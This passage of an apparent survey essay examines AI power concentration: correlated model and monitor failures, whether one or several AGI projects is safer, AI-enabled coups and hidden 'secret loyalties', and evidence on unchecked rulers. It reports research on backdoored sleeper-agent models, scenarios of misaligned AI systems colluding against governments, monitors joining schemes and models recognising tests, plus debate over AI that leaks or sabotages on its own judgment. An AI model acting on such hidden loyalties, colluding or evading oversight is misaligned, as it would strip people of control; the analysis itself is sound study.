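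Mixing models also helps somewhat with computer code. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then simulated votes among five programs at a time. Voting raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem permits, which is discouraging because backup systems matter most in unusual conditions. But stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, the opposite of what Kim's and Goel's teams found with test questions, so models won't necessarily make more similar mistakes as they improve.

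### Could question difficulty explain the overlap?

The main challenge to this evidence is that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed leaderboard data with a statistical model that assigns a difficulty to each question and an ability to each AI model. Allowing for difficulty removed much of the excess correlation and in some cases made it slightly negative.

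But Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the AI models' own mistakes, so a question that every model gets wrong because of a shared flaw looks exactly like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the correlation vanished. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that they can't tell whether the models are independent or so alike that the method fails to detect the similarity.

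Kohli avoided this circularity by measuring difficulty by how much people disagreed. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% with a finer measure. This is some evidence that hard questions aren't the only reason the models make the same errors, although the questions people disagree about aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for models.

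If a world relies on five AI systems and all five fail together, the cause makes little difference at that moment. The situation may have been too hard for them, or their makers may have used the same data. The cause does affect the remedy, because different data and training methods might remove a shared flaw, but a situation too hard for every current system calls for better systems or human control.

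Better systems may matter more than different ones in ordinary oversight too. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examines how often two models accept the same false claim, so that one model's check on the other fails silently. If both have an error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens with probability p^2 + ρp(1 − p). Two models that each accept 10% of false claims will both accept the same false claim 1% of the time if their errors are independent. In one test, the average correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 across families, which would raise that rate to 4.2% and 3.3% respectively.

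The benefit was about as small in the experiment itself. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the verdicts of 15 models from their internal activity. Pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. With a second kind of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. A weak checker from another company may therefore catch less than a strong one from the same company. This supports the part of the single-point-of-failure argument about needing an equally strong rival, but it also means that a rival can't be assumed to be independent.

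### From wrong answers to misaligned goals

None of these experiments measured whether models acquire the same bad goals. A model can fail a mathematics problem without having bad goals, and two models that make the same mistakes on legal questions might behave quite differently if they had a chance to seize power.

Models from different companies may also share some alignment failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public text, derive models from common bases and test them against the same benchmarks, so a different brand name is weak evidence of independence. A dangerous disposition that the shared tests miss could go undetected at every company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that a developer treat severe misalignment in any company's model as evidence about its own, since the theoretical causes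 aren't specific to one way of training.

In the five-system example, sharing half the risk is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.47 between any two systems' failures. Chen measured average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 between models from different families on two sets of questions, so the assumption is plausible if alignment failures overlap about as much as ordinary mistakes do. But nobody has observed enough serious alignment failures in the most capable systems to estimate how often they coincide.

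### Do more projects mean more gambles?

Opponents of the argument draw the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. They say that each project that builds AGI risks producing a misaligned system, and that if one such system could be fatal, humanity should take that risk as few times as possible. The 41% in the table is the risk they fear. They would prefer one tightly controlled project that inspects each system carefully and uses the sound ones to improve alignment research before it builds anything stronger.

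This reply assumes that attack is easier than defence. If a misaligned system could kill or blackmail people faster than aligned systems could protect them, an aligned system that arrived three months earlier would be little help. The assumption may hold only for some kinds of attack. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on ways the arrival of AGI could go wrong, argues that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes repairing software cheap and gives even small organisations round-the-clock protection. The author is less sure about biological weapons. He also suggests that defenders would have an advantage in many settings if they controlled much more computing power than attackers, and a lone rogue system among five equals would be at that disadvantage.

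A single project takes a new gamble with each generation of models. If each generation has a 5% chance of a fatal failure, the chance of at least one over ten generations is about 40%. But a single project can stop more easily than five rivals, who would have to agree to stop together.

Each additional project is also another attempt to solve alignment. If one company found a reliable method, or showed convincingly that standard training produces systems that seek power, the others could learn from it. Sceptics doubt that companies would give such valuable knowledge to competitors. While AI systems are still weak enough for people to contain, an extra project may add more knowledge than danger. That could reverse once a single rogue system can design weapons capable of killing billions.

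### Could misaligned systems cooperate against people?

The benefit of having rival AI systems also depends on whether they oppose one another. Cotra imagines that the systems running the American and Chinese armed forces are both severely misaligned. Even if they had different goals, it might be easier for them to disempower both governments together and divide the gains than to keep serving people. In that case, two systems with unrelated flaws would do as much damage as two with the same flaw, and the world would still look multipolar.

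*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that current models don't behave this way. It calls their misalignment "bounded", meaning that a model may cheat at a task or pursue it too eagerly, but the failure remains related to the task. A second model told to monitor the first will not join it in a secret plan, so adding monitors increases the chance of catching a failure, whereas it would be useless if the monitors colluded. The paper admits that more capable models could scheme covertly, and that testing for this will become harder as models get better at recognising tests.

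Collusion is also a problem if one system dominates, and possibly a worse one. Copies of one misaligned model would already share goals, whereas rivals with different goals would have to find each other, agree on a plan and trust each other to follow it, without alerting any system that was still aligned. Cotra's scenario weakens the case for having rival systems most if nearly all of them are misaligned.

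### Would a single project be more careful?

A project without competitors could spend longer testing its systems. Cotra accepts that a tighter race leaves companies less slack for alignment work, which is one reason she doubts that keeping several companies level is a good solution. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes how Western projects might lengthen their lead over China by merging and pooling their computing power. They could then use some of that lead to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work would be especially valuable.

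However, the pause might never happen. China could respond by merging its projects and speeding up, and slowing down might be politically harder for a project meant to beat China. Forethought found centralisation's overall effect on the risk of AI takeover unclear, and guessed that it would not reduce that risk much.

The five-system example shows how much extra care a single project would need to take. Suppose again that its system has a 10% chance of failure. If any one failure is fatal, five independent rivals match that overall risk only if each has about a 2% chance of failure. If three must fail, each rival could have a chance of nearly 25%, or about 18% if half of the risk were shared. So if the world could survive the first two failures, competition could make every system considerably more dangerous before the overall risk exceeded that of a single project.

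A single project would also lose some of the outsiders most likely to find its mistakes. Competing companies have a commercial reason to publicise faults in a rival's system, and they employ experts who understand the technology well enough to find them. After a merger, most of those experts would either work for the project or no longer have comparable systems to study.

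## How could one group use advanced AI to take and hold power?

A perfectly aligned AI system would do what its controllers wanted, and they might want to rule. Until now, anyone with that ambition has needed the help of thousands of people who could refuse. Soldiers had to follow orders, officials had to issue permits and payments, and workers had to keep the trains and power stations running. Many critics of concentration fear that advanced AI will free rulers from this dependence, because AI systems could do the same jobs and would obey whoever controlled them.

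### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin with several thousand troops and proclaimed a new German government. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut the city down. He gave up after four days. But he had also been helped by a refusal at the start, when the regular army's commanders would not fire on his troops and the elected government had to flee.

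A ruler can also replace people who refuse to help. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his soldiers against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese authorities imprisoned him, and other officers led the troops into the city. The need for human help is an unreliable check on tyranny, but it makes a coup harder to organise because any recruit might report the plot. It also gives rulers a reason to keep many people content after taking power.

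In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to governments that nobody has overthrown. They argue that states and economies have reliably served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. Citizens have explicit means of control, such as voting, but a state also has reason to keep them healthy and educated because it depends on them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. That reason would weaken if most of the state's revenue came from taxes on AI profits.

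The check on coups could disappear without anyone planning it, because businesses and governments that insisted on employing people would lose out to competitors that used AI instead. This could happen years before anyone tried to take advantage of it.

### AI workforces loyal to one leader

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the danger of people deliberately using AI to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025. They thought such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters were heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. They identified three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities.

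An organisation that replaces its staff with AI has to decide whose orders the AI will follow. Human soldiers and officials usually owe loyalty to a constitution or the law, and they know that some orders are illegal. An AI workforce could instead obey the person at the top above all else. A head of state might set this up openly, defending it as efficient or as necessary in an emergency.

The danger is greatest in armed forces, if drones and robots replace soldiers. Davidson and his colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but they think fear of falling behind a rival could lead them to adopt the weapons too quickly. Plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed out.

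AI could take over the work of civil government sooner, since so much of it happens on computers. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, calls this a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter" in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (the IRS is the US tax agency). If a government told human tax officials to go after its political opponents, some of them might leak the order or resign, but the AI officials he imagines would not.

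Barak adds that existing limits on government power don't account for what AI makes possible, such as identifying anonymous people or automating high-stakes decisions about huge numbers of citizens. Legislatures and courts have also adopted AI more slowly than the executive, so they may be unable to restrain an executive that acts at the speed AI allows.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group that someone has deliberately built into an AI system. The system would behave normally in tests and daily use, and act on its loyalty only when it could make a difference. A single compromised model could affect thousands of offices. A government might buy AI officials in good faith, instruct them to obey the law, and not know that they would side with someone else in a crisis.

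A secretly loyal AI system could also pass its loyalty on to its successors, which AI systems increasingly help to build. Years later, an army might adopt a system whose loyalty came from a model that nobody uses any more. Davidson and his colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI projects, who control the training and could replace the employees most likely to notice.

Some experimental evidence suggests that developers can hide dispositions in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt, and standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. But a loyalty that could guide a system through a coup is much more complex than a response to one cue. It would have to affect decisions in many situations, which might give investigators more chances to find it.

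### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

A group with exclusive access to the strongest AI might be able to take power without first placing any of it in the government. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, many people believe that within a decade the leading AI projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent systems that think many times faster than humans. If only a few people could use these systems, they would have better help with political strategy, propaganda and law than all their opponents. They might also be able to develop new weapons or take over the state's existing automated forces. Because AI would do most of the work, few people would have to know about the plan.

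Restrictions meant for safety can create this kind of access. Anthropic and OpenAI already hold back models stronger than the ones they sell, and an executive or official could cite security to further limit who can use them. Barak accepts narrow restrictions against specific, measurable risks but opposes broad ones that would reserve advanced AI for a select few, because unequal access to computing power could lead to unequal political power.

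The three risk factors also reinforce one another. Inspectors with weaker AI than the project they inspect are less likely to find a secret loyalty, and a project that has replaced its researchers with obedient AI has fewer employees who could report one.

### Why a single project would make a coup easier

In a Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson argue that merging the Western AGI projects would make secret loyalties easier to hide, since fewer outside experts would be left to find them. Competing companies can also try to win customers by proving that their AI serves its users and not its maker, which a monopoly has much less need to do.

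A merger would also remove the main commercial reason to share access. A company that keeps its best model to itself risks losing customers to one that sells a better product, but a single project would have no such competitor. Competition makes withholding a model expensive but doesn't always prevent it, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models.

Hadshar and Davidson also expected a single project to become more closely tied to the US government than several projects would. The president has limited attention, so five projects couldn't all be as close to the White House as one could. The single project would also gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would be less able to check each other. This would make it easier for a head of government to obtain an AI workforce personally loyal to them.

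Careful design could reduce these risks. For example, the government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and it could ban the project from political lobbying or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubted that such rules would hold. A competing company has to sell its products to survive, whereas a single project would share access only because a policy required it to, and those in charge could reverse the policy. Their best guess was that centralisation would be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power, but they called this very uncertain.

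Keeping several projects also increases the number of people who might be tempted to seize power, which partly offsets these advantages. Five projects would have five chief executives, although each would have less power and more rivals watching than the head of a single project. Several projects also offer little protection against a head of government who can command all of them.

### Outgrowing everyone else

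A group might not have to seize the state if it became so rich that the state no longer mattered. 80,000 Hours treats this as a separate route to extreme power. Such wealth would be a big change from today, when no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

Suppose one actor produces 25% of world output and uses AI to grow at 30% a year, while everyone else grows at 3%. At the start, its output is a third of everyone else's combined. After t years, this ratio is (1/3) × (1.30/1.03)^t. The actor overtakes the rest of the world in about five years and produces 99% of world output after about 24.

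| Years of unequal growth | Leading actor's share of world output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 15 | 92% |
| 20 | 97% |
| 24 | 99% |

Nobody else gets poorer in this example. The rest of the world roughly doubles its output over the period but ends up with about 1% of the total. A company that started with 1% of world output and grew at the same rate would take about 20 years to reach half and about 40 to reach 99%.

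The calculation assumes that the gap in growth rates lasts for decades. In 24 years the leader's economy would grow more than 500-fold, and it would probably run short of energy, land or minerals long before that. It would have to buy many of these resources from other countries, which would raise their incomes too. Other countries might also copy the technology. If they grew at 15% instead of 3%, the leader would need 46 years to reach a 99% share. If they caught up with its growth rate after five years, its share would stay at 52%.

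Wealth also depends on the state, which enforces a company's claim to its property and can tax the company, break it up or nationalise it. Barak thinks a permanent underclass could not last while democracy survives, because voters in widespread economic pain would force the government to act. He notes that few politicians in either major US party believe in completely free markets.

This reply works better against a company than against a country, since foreigners can't vote in the leading country's elections or tax its wealth. It also depends on voters keeping control of the state. Kulveit and colleagues doubt they will, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit to influence policy and public opinion, which helps them grow even richer.

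### How public understanding could fail

People can't resist a concentration of power that they don't notice. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which the United States still holds elections, and the candidate who offers the most generous material benefits wins. Most people are satisfied because they are getting richer, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people hear and believe. The public might not notice such a shift because events move too fast to follow, or because the people gaining power deliberately interfere with public understanding.

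Cotra suggests that if AI can produce propaganda that persuades people of almost anything, people may need other AI systems to filter information before it reaches them. Control of the filter would then be a source of power. If there were several independent providers, people could compare what different filters let through and a newspaper could investigate the differences, but with only one provider they would have much less chance of discovering what it had removed.

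Some countries may already be vulnerable to this. *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* (Riso, 2026) reports that, in surveys by the EU agency Eurofound, trust in national institutions has declined since the pandemic and is lowest among people who get much of their news from social media. Low trust could make it harder for courts or election officials to warn the public about a real threat, though it could also make people more sceptical of a ruler's propaganda.

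AI could also improve public understanding. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes citizens who use AI agents to check whether the evidence supports a politician's claim and whether the politician previously said the opposite. Such checks now take time and expertise that most people lack. But if the politician's allies control the AI, it may not answer questions about the claims that matter most.

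### How likely is rule by a few people?

Probability estimates for these routes are scarce. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and alignment succeeds. Forethought's newsletter published the estimates in November.

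Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and the head of a democratic government who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government seem to account for only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government is an obstacle, as MacAskill also found.

These figures look more precise than they are. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and gave wide ranges around the results. Such a model can keep someone's guesses consistent with one another, but it can't correct a wrong guess. Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so there are no past cases to check the figures against. They are most useful as a ranking of the dangers by someone who has thought about them in detail.

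The 23% is also conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and being successfully aligned. Someone who gives its arrival an 80% chance, and alignment a 50% chance if it arrives, would put the overall probability at about 9% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23). That figure leaves out any chance that a small group takes control with weaker or less reliable AI, and it doesn't measure how well or badly the rulers would behave.

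### Would existing governments intervene?

Governments have shown that they can restrict an AI company. Riso cites a US government order that limited access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and concludes that Europe could suddenly lose access to advanced AI. The order is also evidence that a leading company can't simply ignore its own government. It is weaker evidence that a government could stop a secret plot, because officials knew about the models they restricted and could act in the open.

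If governments do intervene, they may only shift the danger from AI companies to the state. One reader of Cotra's essay on whether a company could overpower nations thought it much more likely that the state would partly or fully nationalise AI companies. The executive branch could then decide which models to release and what goals they should have. This resembles the route in which a head of government and an AI company work together, one of the two largest in the November estimates.

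MacAskill nevertheless leaned towards a government-led project in his note for Forethought, partly because corporate governance was neither designed nor tested for controlling political power. Heads of government could still pose most of the risk, because governments would probably stop most company leaders even if corporate governance failed to. A head of government faces courts, legislatures and elections, but already commands the forces that would normally stop a coup.

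### Would plotters trust their own AI?

Plotters who replaced their human supporters with AI would have to trust it completely. If it was misaligned, it might expose them, fail at the critical moment or take power for itself. They couldn't rehearse a coup under realistic conditions, and an AI that had obeyed every previous order might behave differently during a real one. A cautious plotter might therefore decide that human accomplices were safer.

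This deterrent works only on people who recognise the danger. A leader who had used obedient AI for years might reasonably expect it to go on obeying, and ambitious people tend to overestimate their chances. Fear of a rival's coup could also persuade someone to act before they were sure of their own systems. The deterrent would be strongest while alignment was visibly unreliable and would weaken as alignment improved, so solving alignment, which everyone wants, would remove one obstacle to a coup. If the plotters were wrong to trust their AI, the result might be an AI takeover, which would be no better.

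### Could AI models refuse to help?

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, developers could try to train it to refuse illegitimate orders, as some people in those jobs would. Anthropic attempts this with Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. In it, the company asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with an illegitimate one even if the request comes from Anthropic.

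A model's refusal to help could hinder a plotter who only uses the model, but it offers less protection against the people who train it, because anyone who controls the weights and the training process can produce a version that doesn't refuse. Having many copies of one model is also a much weaker safeguard than having many soldiers, because soldiers decide more or less separately, while an argument or trick that persuades one copy may persuade all the others.

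Barak calls the constitution's section on concentrated power thoughtful and shares its aim, but he thinks relying on a model's character to prevent a power grab is "doomed to fail". He objects partly on moral grounds. He believes Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance left civil liberties better off, but he wouldn't want an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself when to leak classified information. He considers it deeply undemocratic for AI developers to give their models that power.

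Barak's practical objection is that a model usually lacks the context to recognise a power grab. A human official can go home, read the news and talk to the neighbours, but a model in a classified facility has only the information its operators give it, and each order may look harmless on its own. Armed forces also need systems that follow clear and predictable rules, so he expects strong pressure to give them versions that refuse less often, which are the versions a plotter would most want to use.

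The moral objection applies mainly to AI that acts on its own, such as by leaking documents or sabotaging an operation. A model that declines to help leaves the decision with people, who can do the work themselves or find someone else to do it. Refusing transfers much less power to AI, though it could still be dangerous if a model mistook a lawful order for a coup during a real emergency. The practical objection is harder to answer, because a model can't refuse for the right reasons if it lacks information about what is going on.

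Barak would rely on oversight instead. He points out that some of the limits that make AI a poor moral hero could make it a good inspector. Officials could show an AI monitor more secret material than they would show any person, because they can erase its memory after an inspection. Nobody could hide wrongdoing from it in a large volume of documents. He wants oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong AI systems, and he wants the democratic process to decide how governments use AI.

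Inspecting a model for secret loyalties depends on access that a dominant project could withhold. An inspector using a much weaker model might miss a secret loyalty, and if the inspector borrowed the project's own model, that model might have the same loyalty. Training a model to refuse to help seize power can work without an inspector, but it depends on the honesty of whoever trains the model. If a developer used both safeguards, a plotter in charge of training would have to remove the model's refusals without the inspectors noticing.

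## How do people with unchecked power behave?

A person who used AI to take power might still govern well. People who doubt this often quote the Victorian historian Lord Acton, who wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". They may mean any of three claims. The corruption claim is that holding power makes people worse. The selection claim is that bad people are more likely to seek power and to get it. The insulation claim is that people behave well largely because others can reward or punish them, and a powerful enough person no longer has to care what others do.

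If people with unchecked power behave badly only because the wrong people gain it, choosing leaders carefully would solve the problem. It would help much less if power itself makes people worse, or frees them from the pressures that had kept them decent.

### Do people stay decent because they need each other?

In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) made the insulation claim about AI. The title compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its holder the power to dominate the world and corrupts those who use it.

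He argues that most people want some good things for others but also have other desires, and that society rewards the first kind of desire and punishes some of the second. People could hide their worse motives, but this takes effort and often fails because others can partly see through them. It is often easier to come to want what society rewards, so outside pressure shapes people's real motives as well as their conduct.

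Great power weakens this process. Other people can no longer give or withhold much that the powerful person needs. They also stop passing on unwelcome news, so a ruler may not learn what harm a policy is doing. Selfish desires can then grow more easily. Cotton-Barratt thinks the same is true of companies and governments.

He says we wouldn't want to hand control of the universe to any AI system we know how to build, but he would be unhappy to hand it to a human too. He suspects that a nontrivial fraction of people would do terrible things with absolute power. Society works anyway because many people have roughly similar amounts of power, and they influence and depend on one another.

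Cotton-Barratt offered this as his current picture, which he formed by thinking it through and questioning language models about the main theories. He called the essay deliberately one-sided, and has since said he would usually recommend more substantive research instead.

He thought that several AI projects would restore some of the pressure, because the others could punish one that behaved badly. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* was sceptical because, in their view, OpenAI had acted against its own charter and no other centre of power had reined it in. Musk did sue OpenAI, but he lost because he sued too late. Rivals may be necessary for this kind of discipline, but they don't guarantee it.

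### Experiments on feeling powerful

*Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006) reports the best-known experiments on the claim that power corrupts. In one, people who had been made to feel powerful were more likely to draw an E on their foreheads that read correctly from their own perspective but backwards to an onlooker.

In another experiment, 42 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them. They then read about a colleague who had a bad meal at a restaurant a friend had recommended, and emailed the friend to say it was "marvelous". The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend had no way of knowing. Those who recalled having power were more inclined to think the friend would notice the sarcasm. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

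The effect mostly disappeared in later tests. Ebersole et al. (2016) repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people as part of the Many Labs 3 project and found a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the letter experiment in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, and only one of their samples leaned in the predicted direction.

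Galinsky and three co-authors defended the method in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017), arguing that its effect depends on how easily people can recall an episode of power. Even if they are right, recalling an episode of power is very different from ruling.

Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found that temporary feelings of power had no significant overall effect on how helpful people were. The effect varied with how visible the behaviour was to others, which would make some sense if people behave well partly because others are watching.

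*Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) describes a review of more than 400 studies, led by Tyler Sabey, which found that power amplifies leaders' existing traits. Grigorios Lamprinakos and his co-authors similarly reported in 2024 that power can increase or decrease cheating, depending on which of a person's thoughts it validates. If power mostly amplifies character, it matters a great deal who holds it.

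### Experiments with real power

Some experiments gave people actual power over others' money. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly appointed 162 of 478 Swiss business students as leaders, so selection could not explain the results. Each leader decided anonymously how to pay one or three followers, who had no say.

The default option gave the leader slightly more than each follower. A selfish option gave the leader 50 more points but reduced the followers' combined total by 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 points and reduced the followers' total by 180. Leaders with more followers or more options were more likely to choose an option that enriched them at the group's expense.

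| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the students what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% endorsed the selfish option. The researchers then told everyone the result, appointed leaders and had them make 15 decisions in three stages of five. Some leaders got two extra followers in the second stage and the more lucrative selfish option in the third. Among the leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those with little power avoided it throughout the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

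Students who scored higher on honesty behaved better at the start, but gaining power affected them just as much. The effect was strongest in people with high testosterone. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a similar experiment with 206 people, which tested whether being made the boss of a group task makes people more narcissistic and so leads them to misuse their position.

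These results are the best experimental support for the corruption claim, but temptation may explain part of them. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain by being selfish. Adding followers divided the same loss of 60 points among three people, so each lost 20 instead of 60. Some leaders may have taken the money because each follower would lose little, even if power had not changed their character. But real power also increases temptation and spreads harm among people the ruler never meets, so the experiment may still predict how rulers behave.

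The experiments also provide indirect evidence about the insulation claim. Nobody could punish the leaders, and even among those with little power, more than half broke their own stated standard at least once. The experiments had no comparison group of leaders who faced complaints or dismissal, so they don't show how much of this behavior was due to the lack of consequences.

### Does power attract the wrong people?

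Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that dictators with strong narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits contributed to some of history's worst disasters. Psychologists group these traits with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, as the "dark tetrad". Almost everyone has these traits to some degree, but Althaus and Baumann call people "malevolent" only when at least some of the traits are extreme, as in someone who would kill former friends to consolidate power.

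Althaus and Baumann also argue that malevolent people often rise to power, and that advanced AI would let them do far more damage. Even a modest advantage in competing for power would greatly increase their share of top positions. If, hypothetically, 1% of people were malevolent and were each ten times as likely as other people to reach the top, they would hold about 9% of top positions (0.1 / 1.09).

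Concentration would change the possible outcomes but not that average. With one ruler, there would be a 9% chance that a malevolent person controlled everything. With five equally powerful rulers chosen independently, the chance that at least one was malevolent would be 38%, but the chance that most were would be only about 0.7%. As with misaligned AI systems, which arrangement is safer depends on whether the other rulers could contain a single malevolent one.

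Selection could also favour good candidates. An AI project needs staff and investors, who can refuse to work with someone they distrust, and a board or an electorate might choose a competent person who is reluctant to rule. Jones and Olken's study of national leaders, described below, offers tentative support. It found signs that rulers who had seized power affected their economies more than those who came to office in other ways, though that doesn't mean the others were kinder.

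Screening candidates is also difficult. *What is malevolence?* points out that highly malevolent people can be hard to recognise, and that dark traits are compatible with moral convictions. A person could therefore sincerely want to protect humanity from dangerous AI and still be a terrible choice to control advanced AI. Cotton-Barratt also worries about well-intentioned people, because they are unlikely to imagine themselves abusing power and might justify atrocious acts as "safer".

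### What happened when rulers died in office

Leaders often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so it is hard to tell whether a change of leader causes a change in growth. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, solved this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, at times that had nothing to do with the economy. They compared growth in the five years before each death with the five years after.

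After these deaths, growth changed significantly in autocracies but not detectably in democracies. Jones and Olken estimated that an autocrat one standard deviation better than another would raise annual growth by 2.1 percentage points, enough to make a country more than 80% richer after thirty years. The effect was strongest where no political parties or legislature constrained the ruler. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and then grew by 2.4% a year.

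These examples make autocracy look worse than the full results do. Across all 57 deaths, growth was about as likely to fall as to rise, and the average change was close to zero. Unchecked power thus made a country's growth depend more on who held it. *Leader Value Added*, a later study, points out that this finding reveals little about how much any particular leader contributed to growth.

Jones and Olken also tested a version of Acton's remark. If power gradually corrupts, long-serving rulers should do more harm by the end, and growth should improve more when they die than when newer rulers die. Jones and Olken found no such relationship, which is evidence against the idea that rulers manage the economy worse the longer they hold power. But a ruler can oversee fast growth while torturing opponents, so the finding doesn't show whether long rule makes people crueller.

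### Mass killing and famine

The evidence against unchecked rule is stronger for atrocities. In 2003 the political scientist Barbara Harff compared 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. She estimated that the risk was about three and a half times as high under autocracies as under democracies. Regimes with an exclusionary ideology were also more dangerous, so rulers' beliefs mattered as well as the lack of constraints on them.

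The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. He argued that governments facing elections and critical newspapers have strong reasons to prevent famine. China's famine of 1959 to 1961, by contrast, killed tens of millions of people. Local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests because they were afraid to admit failure, and the state took grain the villages needed. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him.

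This famine fits the insulation claim well. Mao's power discouraged others from telling him that people were starving and protected him from the consequences when he found out, so the famine could happen without his wanting it. AI might fix the reporting problem, since it could estimate a harvest from satellite images and would have no career to protect. But developers can train AI systems to please their users, and a ruler who punishes honest officials might well prefer an AI that flatters.

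### Would a secure ruler be kinder?

Past dictators had good reason to fear coups, uprisings and invasions. Much of their violence was meant to prevent these, so a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less reason for it. Harff's cases partly support this reply, since all began during wars or collapses, when regimes were under threat. Cotton-Barratt concedes a related point, that although people often do unethical things to gain or keep power and then rationalise them, someone with absolute power would no longer need to.

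Security might also make rulers more patient. Jones and Olken cite Mancur Olson and others, who argued that a ruler who expects to stay in power has reason to plan for the long term. Unlike a thief, who takes everything at once, a ruler who will collect taxes for decades gains by letting people prosper. They also cite a 1996 study by Christopher Clague and colleagues, which found that property and contract rights tend to improve the longer an autocrat has ruled. Causation might run the other way, since autocrats who protect property may survive longer.

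Olson's argument is much weaker if AI does most of the work. By the reasoning of Kulveit and colleagues, a ruler who no longer needs people's labour and taxes has less reason to look after them. How well people were treated would then depend much more on whether the ruler cared about them.

Even slight concern for strangers might be enough if AI made the ruler extremely rich. If the economy had grown 500-fold, 1% of its output would be five times the size of the whole original economy. The ruler could give that away and make everyone rich at almost no personal cost. This is probably the most reassuring of the replies, because it doesn't require the ruler to be especially good.

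Abundance makes it cheap for a ruler to share material goods, but some rulers want things they can get only by harming others. A ruler might want everyone to follow one religion, enjoy humiliating enemies, or refuse to tolerate criticism. Wealth and security would make these aims easier to pursue too, since the ruler could afford constant surveillance and would not have to fear a revolt.

Past rulers probably killed more out of fear than a secure ruler would. But a secure ruler who was cruel or fanatical might do worse than Stalin or Mao, because even they depended on soldiers, officials and farmers, and both eventually died and left power to successors who reversed some of their policies. The famine in China is perhaps the most relevant precedent, since fear of being overthrown did not cause it, and more security would not have made Mao listen to warnings.

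Someone using AI to gain control would not be secure at first, because rivals could still stop them and their own systems might fail. During that period, they would have all the usual reasons dictators have for violence, and much better tools for it.

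## Would rule by a benevolent AI power still be wrong?

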